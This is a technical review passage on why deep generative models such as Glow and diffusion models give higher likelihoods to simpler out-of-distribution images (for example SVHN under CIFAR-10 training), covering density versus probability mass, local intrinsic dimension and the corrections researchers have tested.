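Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary, since the ranking is also unchanged if $p_{\text{out}}$ is proportional to the square root of $p_{\text{in}}$. Some other relationships reverse it. For example, the ID data could follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the OOD data a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The OOD density is then proportional to the fourth power of the ID density, so the best detector rejects the inputs with the highest likelihood. Under a perfect model of the ID data, the average OOD input has a log-likelihood 0.54 bits per dimension higher than the average ID input, and treating low likelihood as a sign of OOD data gives an AUROC of practically 0.

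An identity due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem makes the cause explicit. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, write it for ID data $P$, OOD data $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how badly the model fits it. The identity is exact and follows from the definitions. Inversion occurs on average when the OOD data's lower entropy outweighs the model's poorer fit to them. In the Gaussian example, the OOD data have 1 bit less entropy per dimension than the ID data, and the poorer fit offsets only 0.46 bits of that difference.

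Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images but not to the ID images. For both Glow models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CelebA, the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. The noise changes little besides the randomness of the SVHN images, yet it is enough to stop the flows from giving them higher likelihoods than the ID images. A working detector could not use this method, because it would have to know in advance which images were OOD.

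The ideal ratio requires an assumption about OOD data, and designers usually want to avoid making one. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that likelihood ratios are a principled detection method, whereas many papers present them as a fix for a broken likelihood. The lemma supports their argument, but a ratio built on a poor guess about OOD data has no guarantee.

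### Whether a perfect density model would be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the more general objection that density depends on the coordinates used to describe an image. Re-encoding every image with an invertible function $f$ loses no information, but by the change-of-variables formula it divides the density at each point by the absolute value of the determinant of $f$'s Jacobian. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. Le Lan and Dinh hold that with unlimited data, whether a detector flags an image should not depend on the choice of coordinates, since the object in the picture has not changed.

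They prove that for any strictly positive density on a convex space, and almost any continuous positive function, some invertible re-encoding gives each point the density that the function assigns to it. This re-encoding only needs to stretch or squeeze one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, another re-encoding can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution. Re-encoding doesn't change the Neyman–Pearson ratio, because the same Jacobian determinant divides both densities and cancels.

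These theorems show that bad coordinates exist, but not that pixel values are among them. Le Lan and Dinh therefore add an example in ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels in an image are black or almost black, and their colours are spread over a cube of volume 1,000. About one pixel in a thousand is white, but the white pixels occupy a cube of volume 1, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. A particular dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A density threshold would reject the dark grey pixels and accept the white ones, although a person would pick out the white ones as unusual.

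Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures on pairs such as CIFAR-10 vs SVHN to errors in the models' density estimates. They assume that no image could come from both distributions. The true CIFAR-10 density is then zero at every SVHN house number, so a model that assigns house numbers a high density has estimated it wrongly. Le Lan and Dinh disagree with them about the cause of these failures, but cite as close to their own the paper's proof that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter.

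Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere, so the two distributions overlap. This is correct but explains little about this pair. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least 0.1 per pixel value on average (root mean square). The true density at the house number is positive but more than 60 bits per dimension below that of a typical photograph, whereas Glow puts it about one bit per dimension above. If the two kinds of image are even modestly distinct, most of that discrepancy is estimation error.

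Kamkari and colleagues found evidence against the estimation view by replacing the ID test images with samples from the model itself, which a flow fits perfectly by definition. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the flow's AUROC fell from 0.063 to 0.014, and the diffusion model's fell from 0.064 to 0.000. The flow's exact density for its own samples therefore fails to separate them from SVHN images, which confirms Le Lan and Dinh's main point in a realistic setting.

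The models do not match their training distributions, however. If they did, their samples and fresh test images would have the same spread of likelihoods, and here they clearly don't. A flow trained on MNIST even ranks its own generated digits below FashionMNIST clothing (0.007), although it ranks real digits above clothing every time (1.000). The diffusion results are less certain than the flow results, because the samples come from the random reverse process while the likelihoods come from the ODE, and because one of the paper's tables gives 0.000 for generated MNIST digits vs FashionMNIST while another gives 0.843 on a smaller sample. Both tables give 0.000 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

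The two positions are compatible. Even a perfect density can fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs, as the Gaussian example shows, and models trained on CIFAR-10 probably also assign the wrong density to SVHN. Neither point explains how a model can fit photographs well and still be so wrong about house numbers.

### Density and probability mass

A model trained on photographs almost never generates a house number, even though it assigns house numbers a higher density than photographs. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by distinguishing density from probability mass, the chance that a sample falls in a given region. Mass is roughly density times volume, so the model will almost never sample from even a very high-density region if its volume is small enough.

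Their example is a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians far apart, one for ID data and one for OOD data. The ID Gaussian is a flat disc, with width $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller width $\varepsilon$ in the third. The OOD Gaussian is a thin needle, with width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The needle has a tiny weight $\delta$, the fraction of samples that come from it. The density at the centre of a Gaussian is its weight divided by $(2\pi)^{3/2}$ times the product of its widths. With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this gives:

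| | ID disc | OOD needle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Product of widths | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Density at the centre | 634 | 6,349 |
| Effective volume (share ÷ density) | 0.0016 | 0.00000016 |

The density is ten times higher at the OOD centre than at the in-distribution centre, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the OOD component. In general, the narrow OOD component has the higher peak whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than about $\sigma\delta$.

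The same arithmetic shows why training would hardly correct the error. The maximum-likelihood objective depends only on the density at the training images. Moving 0.1% of the probability to the needle multiplies the density at each ID image by 0.999, which lowers its log-likelihood by about 0.0014 bits. A model can therefore have an almost perfect average likelihood on ID data, the usual measure, and still be badly wrong in a region that contains no such data.

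### Why the unfamiliar images have to be simpler

The number of wide directions around a point is its local intrinsic dimension (LID), which is 2 for the disc and 1 for the needle. Suppose a model in many dimensions has an ID component with LID $d_{\text{in}}$ and weight $w_{\text{in}}$, an OOD component with LID $d_{\text{out}}$ and weight $w_{\text{out}}$, and the same two widths throughout. Dividing one peak density by the other gives

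$$\log\frac{p(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{out}})}{p(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{in}})} = \log\frac{w_{\text{out}}}{w_{\text{in}}} + (d_{\text{in}} - d_{\text{out}})\log\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

The first term is strongly negative because OOD images almost never appear among the samples. The total can therefore be positive only if the second term is positive and large, which requires $d_{\text{out}} < d_{\text{in}}$. If the OOD images were more complex, they would occupy a large volume, so a high density there would give them a large probability mass and the model would visibly generate them. This matches the measured asymmetry between CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and SVHN vs CIFAR-10.

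In an image model the dimension term can be very large. If the wide directions are 100 times as wide as the narrow ones, each missing direction adds about 6.6 bits. Fifty missing directions would then offset a weight of $10^{-100}$, which is so small that the model would in practice never generate such an image. Glow's advantage of roughly 3,300 bits for an SVHN image would correspond to about 500 missing directions beyond those needed to offset the weight.

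The formula is exact for these Gaussians, but extending it to real images is heuristic. Having fewer dimensions is also only one way for OOD data to be simpler and receive higher likelihood. They can instead vary less in each dimension, as in the earlier pair of Gaussians, where one had half the spread of the other. For general models, Kamkari and colleagues start from a 2022 theorem by Tempczyk and colleagues about how quickly a density changes when it is blurred with slight noise. They approximate a high-dimensional ball with a Gaussian and conclude that LID determines how fast the probability inside a small ball grows with its radius. The step from this growth rate to the amount of probability mass around an image is informal.

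### Combining likelihood with local dimension

A detector can use this idea if it can estimate the LID of a single image. The usual estimators look at an image's nearest neighbours in a dataset, which an OOD image doesn't have. Kamkari and colleagues adapted an estimator by Stanczuk and colleagues that needs only a trained diffusion model:

1. Add a very small amount of noise to the image, and repeat this more times than the image has dimensions.
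2. Compute the score at each noisy copy. At low noise the score points straight back towards the surface on which the model concentrates its probability, so it lies in a direction that leaves the surface.
3. Collect the scores as the columns of a matrix and count its singular values above a threshold. The count is the number of independent directions that leave the surface.
4. Subtract the count from the total number of dimensions. The directions that remain lie along the surface.

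Estimating the dimension for one CIFAR-10 image takes more than 3,072 network evaluations. Kamkari and colleagues set the threshold so that the average estimate over 80 training images matched that of a nearest-neighbour method. On artificial 800-dimensional data with known dimensions between 50 and 200, the estimates settled at the true values over a range of thresholds. On real image datasets they differ greatly from those of established methods, but detection only requires them to rank the images correctly. For flows, a similar count uses the singular values of the network's Jacobian matrix.

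The detection rule then accepts an image as ID only if its likelihood and its LID are both above their thresholds. It rejects images with low likelihood as OOD, as usual, but also those with high likelihood and low LID, because the density there is probably a thin spike. The AUROCs below come from a neural spline flow, which is a more expressive flow than Glow, and from a diffusion model scored with the ODE likelihood.

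| Pair | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
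| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |

When trained on CIFAR-10, the diffusion model and the flow both assign higher likelihoods to SVHN, and to the same degree. Numerical error does not explain this result. Kamkari and colleagues solved the ODE in 25 steps and estimated the divergence with 25 random vectors, and SVHN still scored higher when they increased either number. With FashionMNIST as the training set and MNIST as the unfamiliar one, more steps made the AUROC worse.

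LID separates ID from OOD images as the explanation predicts. Used alone with the diffusion model, it scores 0.944 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.912 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST. When the pairs are reversed, the scores fall to 0.005 and 0.004, because the OOD images then have higher LID than the ID images. The choice of LID also matters, since replacing it with the score norm, another measure of how sharply peaked the density is, left FashionMNIST vs MNIST at 0.240.

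The figures for the combined rule overstate how well it would work in practice. Two thresholds don't give a single ranking of images, so Kamkari and colleagues measured the area under the curve of the best results that any pair of thresholds achieves. Finding those pairs requires labelled OOD images. Since either threshold can be set so low that it has no effect, the result cannot be worse than that of the better score used alone. On all four dataset pairs for which the paper reports LID alone, the two results are exactly equal. A designer without OOD examples would have to fix both thresholds in advance and accept false alarms from each. The rule also adds little on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where the images are about equally complex.

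### What the highest-density images look like

If simple images occupy thin regions of high density, a search for the densest points of a diffusion model should find simple images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) searches for the mode, the most probable of the many clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. The paper proves that an ODE follows the mode exactly if the mode moves smoothly as the noise decreases. But this smooth path may not exist, and for CIFAR-10 one step of the ODE requires at least 6,000 times as much computation as a score evaluation.

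The practical sampler drops the expensive term. It runs the ordinary random reverse process down to a chosen noise level, then continues without adding random noise. This finds the mode almost exactly if the data are Gaussian and approximates it for photographs. The conclusions don't depend on reaching the true maximum, because the ODE is used to measure the likelihood of each sampled image separately from the sampling procedure. The table shows average NLLs in bits per dimension, using the setting that gave the highest-density images for each model. FFHQ is a collection of face photographs.

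| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| FFHQ, 256×256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256×256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

Negative values are possible because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For the face model, the difference is about a million bits per image. Ordinary sampling never produced such images, so they must have very little probability mass.

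The images with the highest densities were blurry. When the sampler dropped the randomness at a higher noise level, it produced flat, cartoon-like drawings, which still had higher densities than realistic samples. At the highest levels, it produced blank images. None of the training sets contained cartoons. Stable Diffusion, which runs diffusion on compressed image codes, behaved similarly.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 FFHQ test photographs by six different amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it further, although the faces stayed the same. Across the 1,344 blurred and unblurred images, those that compressed losslessly to smaller PNG files tended to have higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. Blur accounts for some of that correlation, because it affects both quantities and six-sevenths of the images were blurred. The correlation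 could be much weaker among the unblurred photographs alone.

They attribute the pattern to LID, in line with Kamkari and colleagues, and offer this as an intuitive explanation. For an idealised case one can derive it from the ELBO. Suppose the images that resemble a given image form a flat sheet of dimension $k$, much wider than the noise. An ideal denoiser removes any noise that pushes the image off the sheet. It cannot remove noise along the sheet, because the result is another plausible image. The expected squared error is then $k/\text{SNR}$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and adding up the errors with the likelihood's weights gives

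$$L_{\text{diffusion}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\int_{\text{SNR}_{\min}}^{\text{SNR}_{\max}} \frac{k}{\text{SNR}}\; d\,\text{SNR} = \frac{k}{2}\log\frac{\text{SNR}_{\max}}{\text{SNR}_{\min}}$$

Every extra direction of variation adds the same amount to the NLL. Over a range in which the noise shrinks 100-fold relative to the image, that amount is 6.6 bits, the same as in the two-Gaussian formula. A real denoiser would assign a higher likelihood to a simple OOD image in this way only if it could denoise the image well without having trained on anything like it.

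### Causes specific to flows

This arithmetic does not explain why a network trained on photographs puts its spare density on house numbers in particular. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) explain this for flows in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They found that flows built from coupling layers, the scale-and-shift layers that Glow uses, learn correlations between nearby pixels and general-purpose image transformations, which are not specific to the training set.

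This could inflate a likelihood. If a coupling layer can accurately predict one half of the pixels from the other, it can subtract its prediction and magnify the small remainder, which raises the determinant term. Neighbouring pixels can be predicted from one another in almost any smooth image, whatever it depicts. Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by redesigning the coupling layers to favour the content of the training images, so architecture affects how badly a flow fails.

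Diffusion models have no coupling layers, and neither do PixelCNN and the VAE, which also give simpler unfamiliar images higher likelihood. A broader version of the explanation might cover them all. At low noise, a denoiser can clean a smooth area by averaging neighbouring pixels. A denoiser trained on photographs can do this on house numbers too, and low noise levels carry the most weight in the likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues suppose that other models resemble flows in this respect, but they acknowledge that the work on flows doesn't settle anything about diffusion models. Local smoothness is unlikely to be the whole cause, because in Goodier and Campbell's loss curves the CIFAR-10 model also denoises SVHN more accurately than CIFAR-10 images at high noise levels, where only the broad layout and colours of the image remain.

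## Experiments that split or correct the diffusion likelihood

The ELBO is a weighted sum of a diffusion model's denoising losses on an image at different noise levels, so researchers can separate and reweight the terms without training a new model. At low noise the image is still clear, and the loss measures how well the network handles fine texture. Higher noise levels retain only coarse structure, as *SCOPED* (2025) notes, so the loss there depends more on layout and content. If simple images get their high likelihood mainly from texture, reweighting the low-noise terms should correct their ranking.

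### Loss profiles across noise levels

For a network trained only on FashionMNIST's clothing images, Goodier and Campbell found that the loss is lower on MNIST digits at low noise and lower on clothing at higher noise. They attribute the lower loss on digits to complexity, since faint noise is easier to pick out in a simple image, whether or not the network has seen such images before. Under heavy noise, the network has to fill in the image content from what it learned in training, which favors clothing.

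For CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the curves never cross, but SVHN's advantage is smaller than under the model trained on SVHN. One possible explanation is that SVHN's simplicity favors it under both models, while training favors the dataset each model was trained on. The two effects would then add up under the SVHN model and oppose each other under the CIFAR-10 model, where training reduces SVHN's advantage but not enough to reverse the ranking.

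The ELBO term for the lowest noise level can produce the failure by itself. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) kept only this term, which measures how well the model recovers the clean image from its least noisy version, because computing the full bound with gradients took about a minute per image. They trained diffusion models on four datasets and scored all four test sets with each model. The choice of training set had little effect on how the datasets ranked, much as with Glow.

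### What reweighting does to the likelihood

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, worked out what a weighted sum of denoising losses measures. They describe noise by $\lambda$, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. If $e(\lambda)$ is the average squared error in the predicted noise for image $\mathbf{x}$ at level $\lambda$, the general weighted loss adds up these errors over all noise levels:

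$$\mathcal{L}_w(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int e(\lambda)\,w(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Setting $w = 1$ everywhere gives the negative ELBO, up to a constant, so the likelihood weights all noise levels equally on the $\lambda$ scale. Its weights looked steep per timestep because the first few steps of the usual schedule cover a wide range of $\lambda$.

Let $\ell(t;\mathbf{x})$ be the part of the unweighted integral that covers noise level $t$ and above. Kingma and Gao prove that $\ell(t;\mathbf{x})$ is the expected negative ELBO of the noisy image $\mathbf{x}_t$, up to a constant. Each increase in the weight $w$ at level $t$ adds a portion of $\ell(t;\mathbf{x})$ to the weighted loss. So if $w$ never decreases as noise increases, the loss is an average of negative ELBOs for noisy copies of the image, and it measures how likely the image is after blurring the model's distribution with noise. If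 $w$ falls anywhere, some of those ELBOs enter with the opposite sign, and the loss is no longer such an average.

Adding noise can restore the higher density to ID data in cases like the one Kamkari and colleagues illustrated, where ID data formed a flat disc and OOD data a thin needle. The needle held a thousandth of the probability, but its density at the centre was ten times the disc's. The disc was only 0.0001 wide in one direction and the needle in two, and noise of width 0.01 thickens each of these directions about a hundredfold. The peak density therefore falls from 634 to about 6.3 for the disc and from 6,349 to about 0.63 for the needle, so the ID data now have ten times the density. The needle loses its advantage because, with noise, the density at a point reflects the probability mass around it.

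Reweighting the likelihood's terms with positive weights cannot correct the ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because the two datasets rank in the same order at every noise level. A detector has to subtract some terms from others.

### The complexity-corrected likelihood ratio

Goodier and Campbell's detection score does this subtraction. It borrows from an earlier method for autoregressive models, which divides the likelihood by that of a second, "background" model meant to capture generic image statistics. Here the low-noise terms of the same diffusion model play the part of the background. For a noise threshold $k$ out of $T$ levels, the average loss below the threshold is

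$$\mathcal{L}^{<k} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t<k} w(t)\,\|\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}_{\theta,t} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|_1, \qquad w(t) = 0.5 + \frac{t}{T}$$

and $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$ is the same average over all levels. Both stand in for negative log-likelihoods, so the log of the full likelihood over the background likelihood is

$$\text{CCLR} = -\mathcal{L}^{<T} - \left(-\mathcal{L}^{<k}\right) = \mathcal{L}^{<k} - \mathcal{L}^{<T}$$

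A low value marks an image as OOD. Splitting the full average into its parts below and above the threshold makes the score easier to interpret:

$$\text{CCLR} = \left(1 - \frac{k}{T}\right)\left(\mathcal{L}^{<k} - \mathcal{L}^{\ge k}\right)$$

The factor in front is the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on the difference between low-noise and high-noise loss. An image counts as familiar if the network denoises it well under heavy noise, given how hard its texture is to denoise. This works even if the curves don't cross, as long as the CIFAR-10 images' extra loss is larger at low noise than at high noise.

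Goodier and Campbell chose the absolute error (the L1 loss) because earlier work on image-to-image diffusion had found that it makes samples less diverse. They wanted a model that stays close to its training data and is less likely to invent plausible content, and they also cite more stable training. But minimising absolute error yields the median of the possible noise values, while the score requires their mean, so the sum is not strictly an ELBO.

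Goodier and Campbell support the linear weight with Kingma and Gao's theorem, arguing that the weight rises with $t$. But the theorem concerns the weight on the $\lambda$ scale. With Goodier and Campbell's cosine noise schedule, the linear weight converts to roughly $(0.5 + t/T)\sin(\pi t/T)$ on that scale, which rises until about 59% of the way through the schedule and then falls to zero. The theorem also assumes squared error. The linear weight is better seen as a practical choice than as a likelihood for noisy images.

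To score an image, the algorithm makes 100 noisy copies at evenly spaced levels and passes them through the network once to compute the full loss. Only a fraction $k/T$ of these copies lie below the threshold, so it passes the whole batch through the network another $T/k$ times to collect 100 low-noise losses. The last column of the table follows from this.

| Detection score | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Network evaluations per image |
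|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 0.784 | 0.941 | 100 |
| Ratio, $k/T = 1/2$ | 0.985 | 0.964 | 300 |
| Ratio, $k/T = 1/3$ | 1.000 | 0.958 | 400 |
| Ratio, $k/T = 1/5$ | 1.000 | 0.955 | 600 |
| Ratio, $k/T = 1/10$ | 1.000 | 0.960 | 1,100 |
| Ratio, $k/T = 1/20$ | 1.000 | 0.947 | 2,100 |

Much of this computation is wasted because the repeated passes also process high-noise copies that the algorithm then does not use. Placing 100 copies directly below the threshold would require only 200 evaluations for any $k$.

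The ratio separates clothing from digits completely at most thresholds. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, it appears to improve only slightly on the full loss, but the full-loss figures may have a reversed sign. If they do, the true improvement is from about 0.06 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and from 0.22 to 1.00 on clothing vs digits.

### Choosing the threshold without OOD data

The best threshold differs between the two pairs, and the headline AUROCs (0.964 and 1.000) come from picking the threshold that scores highest on the test images, which a designer without OOD examples cannot do. For these pairs, AUROC would drop only slightly without that choice. Fixing $k/T$ at 1/3 in advance gives 0.958 and 1.000, and even the worst threshold gives 0.947 and 0.985.

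In both pairs, though, the OOD images are the simpler ones, which is the case the ratio was designed for. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10, the OOD photographs have more texture, so their low-noise loss is high, which by itself makes them look in-distribution under this score. Their high-noise loss should also be high, which pushes the score the other way, and the net result probably depends on $k$. Goodier and Campbell report no AUROC for the ratio in this direction. Results for a single noise level also vary with the level chosen, as Järve and colleagues show by plotting diffusion loss at three levels for models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

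ID data can determine a different threshold, the detection score at which the system rejects an image. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that ID images alone are enough to fix the rate of false alarms. But ID images can't be used to estimate how many OOD images the detector will miss, and the choice of $k$ affects that number.

### Subtracting the compressed size

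The input-complexity correction subtracts an image's compressed size from its NLL, so it measures complexity without using the model. Heng and colleagues applied it to all twelve of their dataset pairs. Each cell below gives the AUROC before and after the correction.

| Trained on | vs CIFAR-10 | vs SVHN | vs CelebA | vs CIFAR-100 | vs Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.091 → 0.921 | 0.574 → 0.516 | 0.521 → 0.519 | 0.609 → 0.553 |
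| SVHN | 0.990 → 0.080 | – | 0.999 → 0.028 | 0.992 → 0.100 | 0.983 → 0.174 |
| CelebA | 0.814 → 0.485 | 0.105 → 0.972 | – | 0.786 → 0.510 | 0.809 → 0.559 |

The correction fixes detection on both pairs where SVHN is the OOD set but ruins it on all four where SVHN is the ID set. It also removes most of the CelebA model's ability to detect other photographs. The average over the twelve pairs falls from 0.689 to 0.451, which is slightly worse than guessing.

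Overcorrection would produce this pattern. Suppose the NLL of an image is roughly $aC + u$, where $C$ is its compressed size and $u$ measures how unfamiliar it is. Subtracting $C$ leaves $(a-1)C + u$, which still depends on complexity unless $a = 1$. If NLL grows more slowly than file size, $a$ is below 1 and complex images look familiar. This is plausible for a diffusion model, which predicts texture much better than a standard image compressor. The implementation may also matter, because Heng and colleagues had no official code for the method and used another group's version.

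Multiplying the file size by a fitted coefficient before subtracting it might prevent the reversal on the SVHN-trained model, but the coefficient may be hard to estimate from ID images alone. Bomatter and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the choice of compressor is arbitrary and that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

### Typicality tests

A typicality test still uses the likelihood but flags unusually high values as well as low ones. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* applies this test to a diffusion likelihood split by scale. The model separates each CIFAR-10 image into a coarse 16×16 version and the detail needed to restore full size, using either wavelets or a Laplacian pyramid, which stores the differences between successively blurred images. One diffusion model learns the distribution of the coarse version,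 and another learns the distribution of the detail given the coarse version. The transforms preserve volume, so the two log-likelihoods add up to that of the original image.

All the models trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD sets were SVHN, images of one constant value, and uniform random noise.

| OOD images | Plain variational diffusion model | Cascade, Laplacian pyramid | Cascade, wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
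| SVHN | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Constant images | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.83 for the plain model and 0.92 for the wavelet cascade, but the two artificial sets raise both averages considerably. On SVHN, even the better cascade misranks about a quarter of image pairs.

If the log-likelihoods of both datasets are normally distributed with equal variance, the two-sided test changes an ordinary AUROC of $A$ to $A^2 + (1-A)^2$. An AUROC of 0.091, where likelihood ranks the datasets in the wrong order, rises to 0.83, but one of 0.814, where the order is already right, falls to 0.70. An AUROC of 0.5 does not change, because the test cannot separate datasets whose likelihoods have the same distribution.

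The plain model's 0.53 is well below 0.83. Sampling error may explain part of the gap, because the experiment used 20 random terms to estimate each bound instead of the full sum, and the paper reports that detection improves with more terms. The cascades also fit CIFAR-10 better, at 2.35 and 2.36 bits per dimension against 2.49 for the plain model. It is therefore unclear how much of the cascades' advantage comes from splitting the image by scale.

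Dauncey and colleagues also tested diffusion models with the typicality test and with their own detector, which uses the size of the gradients in each layer of the network. Neither did better on most dataset pairs, although the gradient method had the higher average AUROC. For both methods, the terms with less noise were more informative. This seems to conflict with Goodier and Campbell, who regard those terms as the most corrupted. Both findings can be true if low-noise loss mainly reflects image complexity. It would then mislead a detector that flags only high loss, but help one that flags unusually high or low loss.

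### Information on the path to noise

The ODE likelihood splits differently, into the density of the noise endpoint and the divergence accumulated along the path. Bomatter and colleagues trained flow-matching models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA and examined the endpoint. The endpoint's Gaussian log-density depends only on the vector's length, so a smooth pattern and static of equal length receive the same value. Traces of the image that remain in the noise therefore cannot be detected from the likelihood.

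Their detector tests for such traces directly. It treats the 3,072 values of the endpoint as separate draws from a standard normal distribution, then checks whether their histogram has the right shape and whether neighbouring values are correlated. The detection score is whichever of the two results is more extreme relative to ID images. The detector did better than likelihood, typicality and a third method that combines the likelihood with its two components. Bomatter and colleagues conclude that typicality and the combined method reduce the failure on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but keep some of the likelihood's biases.

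Similar evidence exists outside images. Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, trained a diffusion model on three-dimensional structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them. They held out seven protein families as OOD data and added two sets closer to the training data. ODE likelihoods ranked eight of the nine sets in line with their measured similarity to the training data. The ninth set, which had simple interactions, looked ID. Adding eighteen measurements of the ODE path, such as how direct it is, corrected that mistake.

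### Evidence about the cause

These experiments change the detection score but not the images, and most also leave the model unchanged. A successful correction shows that the model's outputs, combined with whatever the correction adds, can separate two datasets, but not that complexity caused the inversion. Subtracting file size would help a model trained on CIFAR-10 detect SVHN even if its likelihoods were useless, because SVHN's house numbers usually compress to smaller files. The natural control is to train on SVHN and test on CIFAR-10, where the compression correction fails.

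The crossing curves for FashionMNIST vs MNIST are stronger evidence because they involve no correction. With the same model and images, the ranking changes with the noise level alone, so the inversion for that pair comes from the low-noise terms. This does not explain CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, whose curves never cross. The cause there could be SVHN's simpler layout and colour, or a general denoising ability that transfers to house numbers at every noise level. Reweighting the terms cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would take images that differ in layout but match in texture, or a model that does not work on raw pixels.

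## Experiments that move the likelihood from pixels to learned features

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which usually come from the layer just before a classifier's output. Researchers can train a diffusion model on the features of ID images and compute its likelihood with the same ODE formula as before. The detection score is still the likelihood, but of features instead of pixels. If SVHN images then get lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, as they should, the earlier failure would seem to come from using pixels, not from using likelihood.

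That inference needs care because Le Lan and Dinh's re-encodings changed an image's coordinates without losing any information, whereas an encoder discards most of the information in an image. What it keeps depends on the images and labels used to train it.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran this test on flows in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They took 1,792 features per image from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained separate flows on the features of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. Flows trained on pixels all gave SVHN the highest likelihood, whereas each flow trained on features gave its own training set the highest average likelihood. The AUROCs were close to 1 for the SVHN and CelebA feature flows, but the CIFAR-10 one reached only 0.73 against SVHN. An image has 3,072 pixel values, less than twice the number of features, so they conclude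 that high dimensionality alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. Local intrinsic dimension could still be part of the explanation, since it may differ between pixels and features much more than the number of values does.

### Diffusion likelihoods on ImageNet features

Ding and colleagues applied the test to diffusion models. On pixels, the likelihood had ranked SVHN and CIFAR-10 the wrong way round, but it became useful for separating them on features from a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10. Their main experiments use ImageNet-1K, the standard thousand-class version of ImageNet, as the ID dataset, and Textures, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O (varied photographs) and iNaturalist (plants and animals) as the OOD datasets.

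Modeling features takes much less compute than modeling images. The diffusion model is a plain fully connected network with 12 residual blocks. It trained in about 12 minutes on one GPU and scored 1,500 feature vectors per second.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four OOD sets. The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's features to those of its 50th-nearest training image. ViM, a strong classifier-based detector, combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how far the features lie from the main directions of variation in the training set. ViM has no entry for the self-supervised encoders because it needs a classifier trained with labels, and these encoders learn from images alone.

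| Encoder | Training | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Supervised | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Swin | Supervised | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.941 |
| DeiT | Supervised | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
| ResNet-50d | Supervised | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.892 |
| RepVGG | Supervised | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| BiT | Supervised | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.909 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 0.932 | 0.931 | – |
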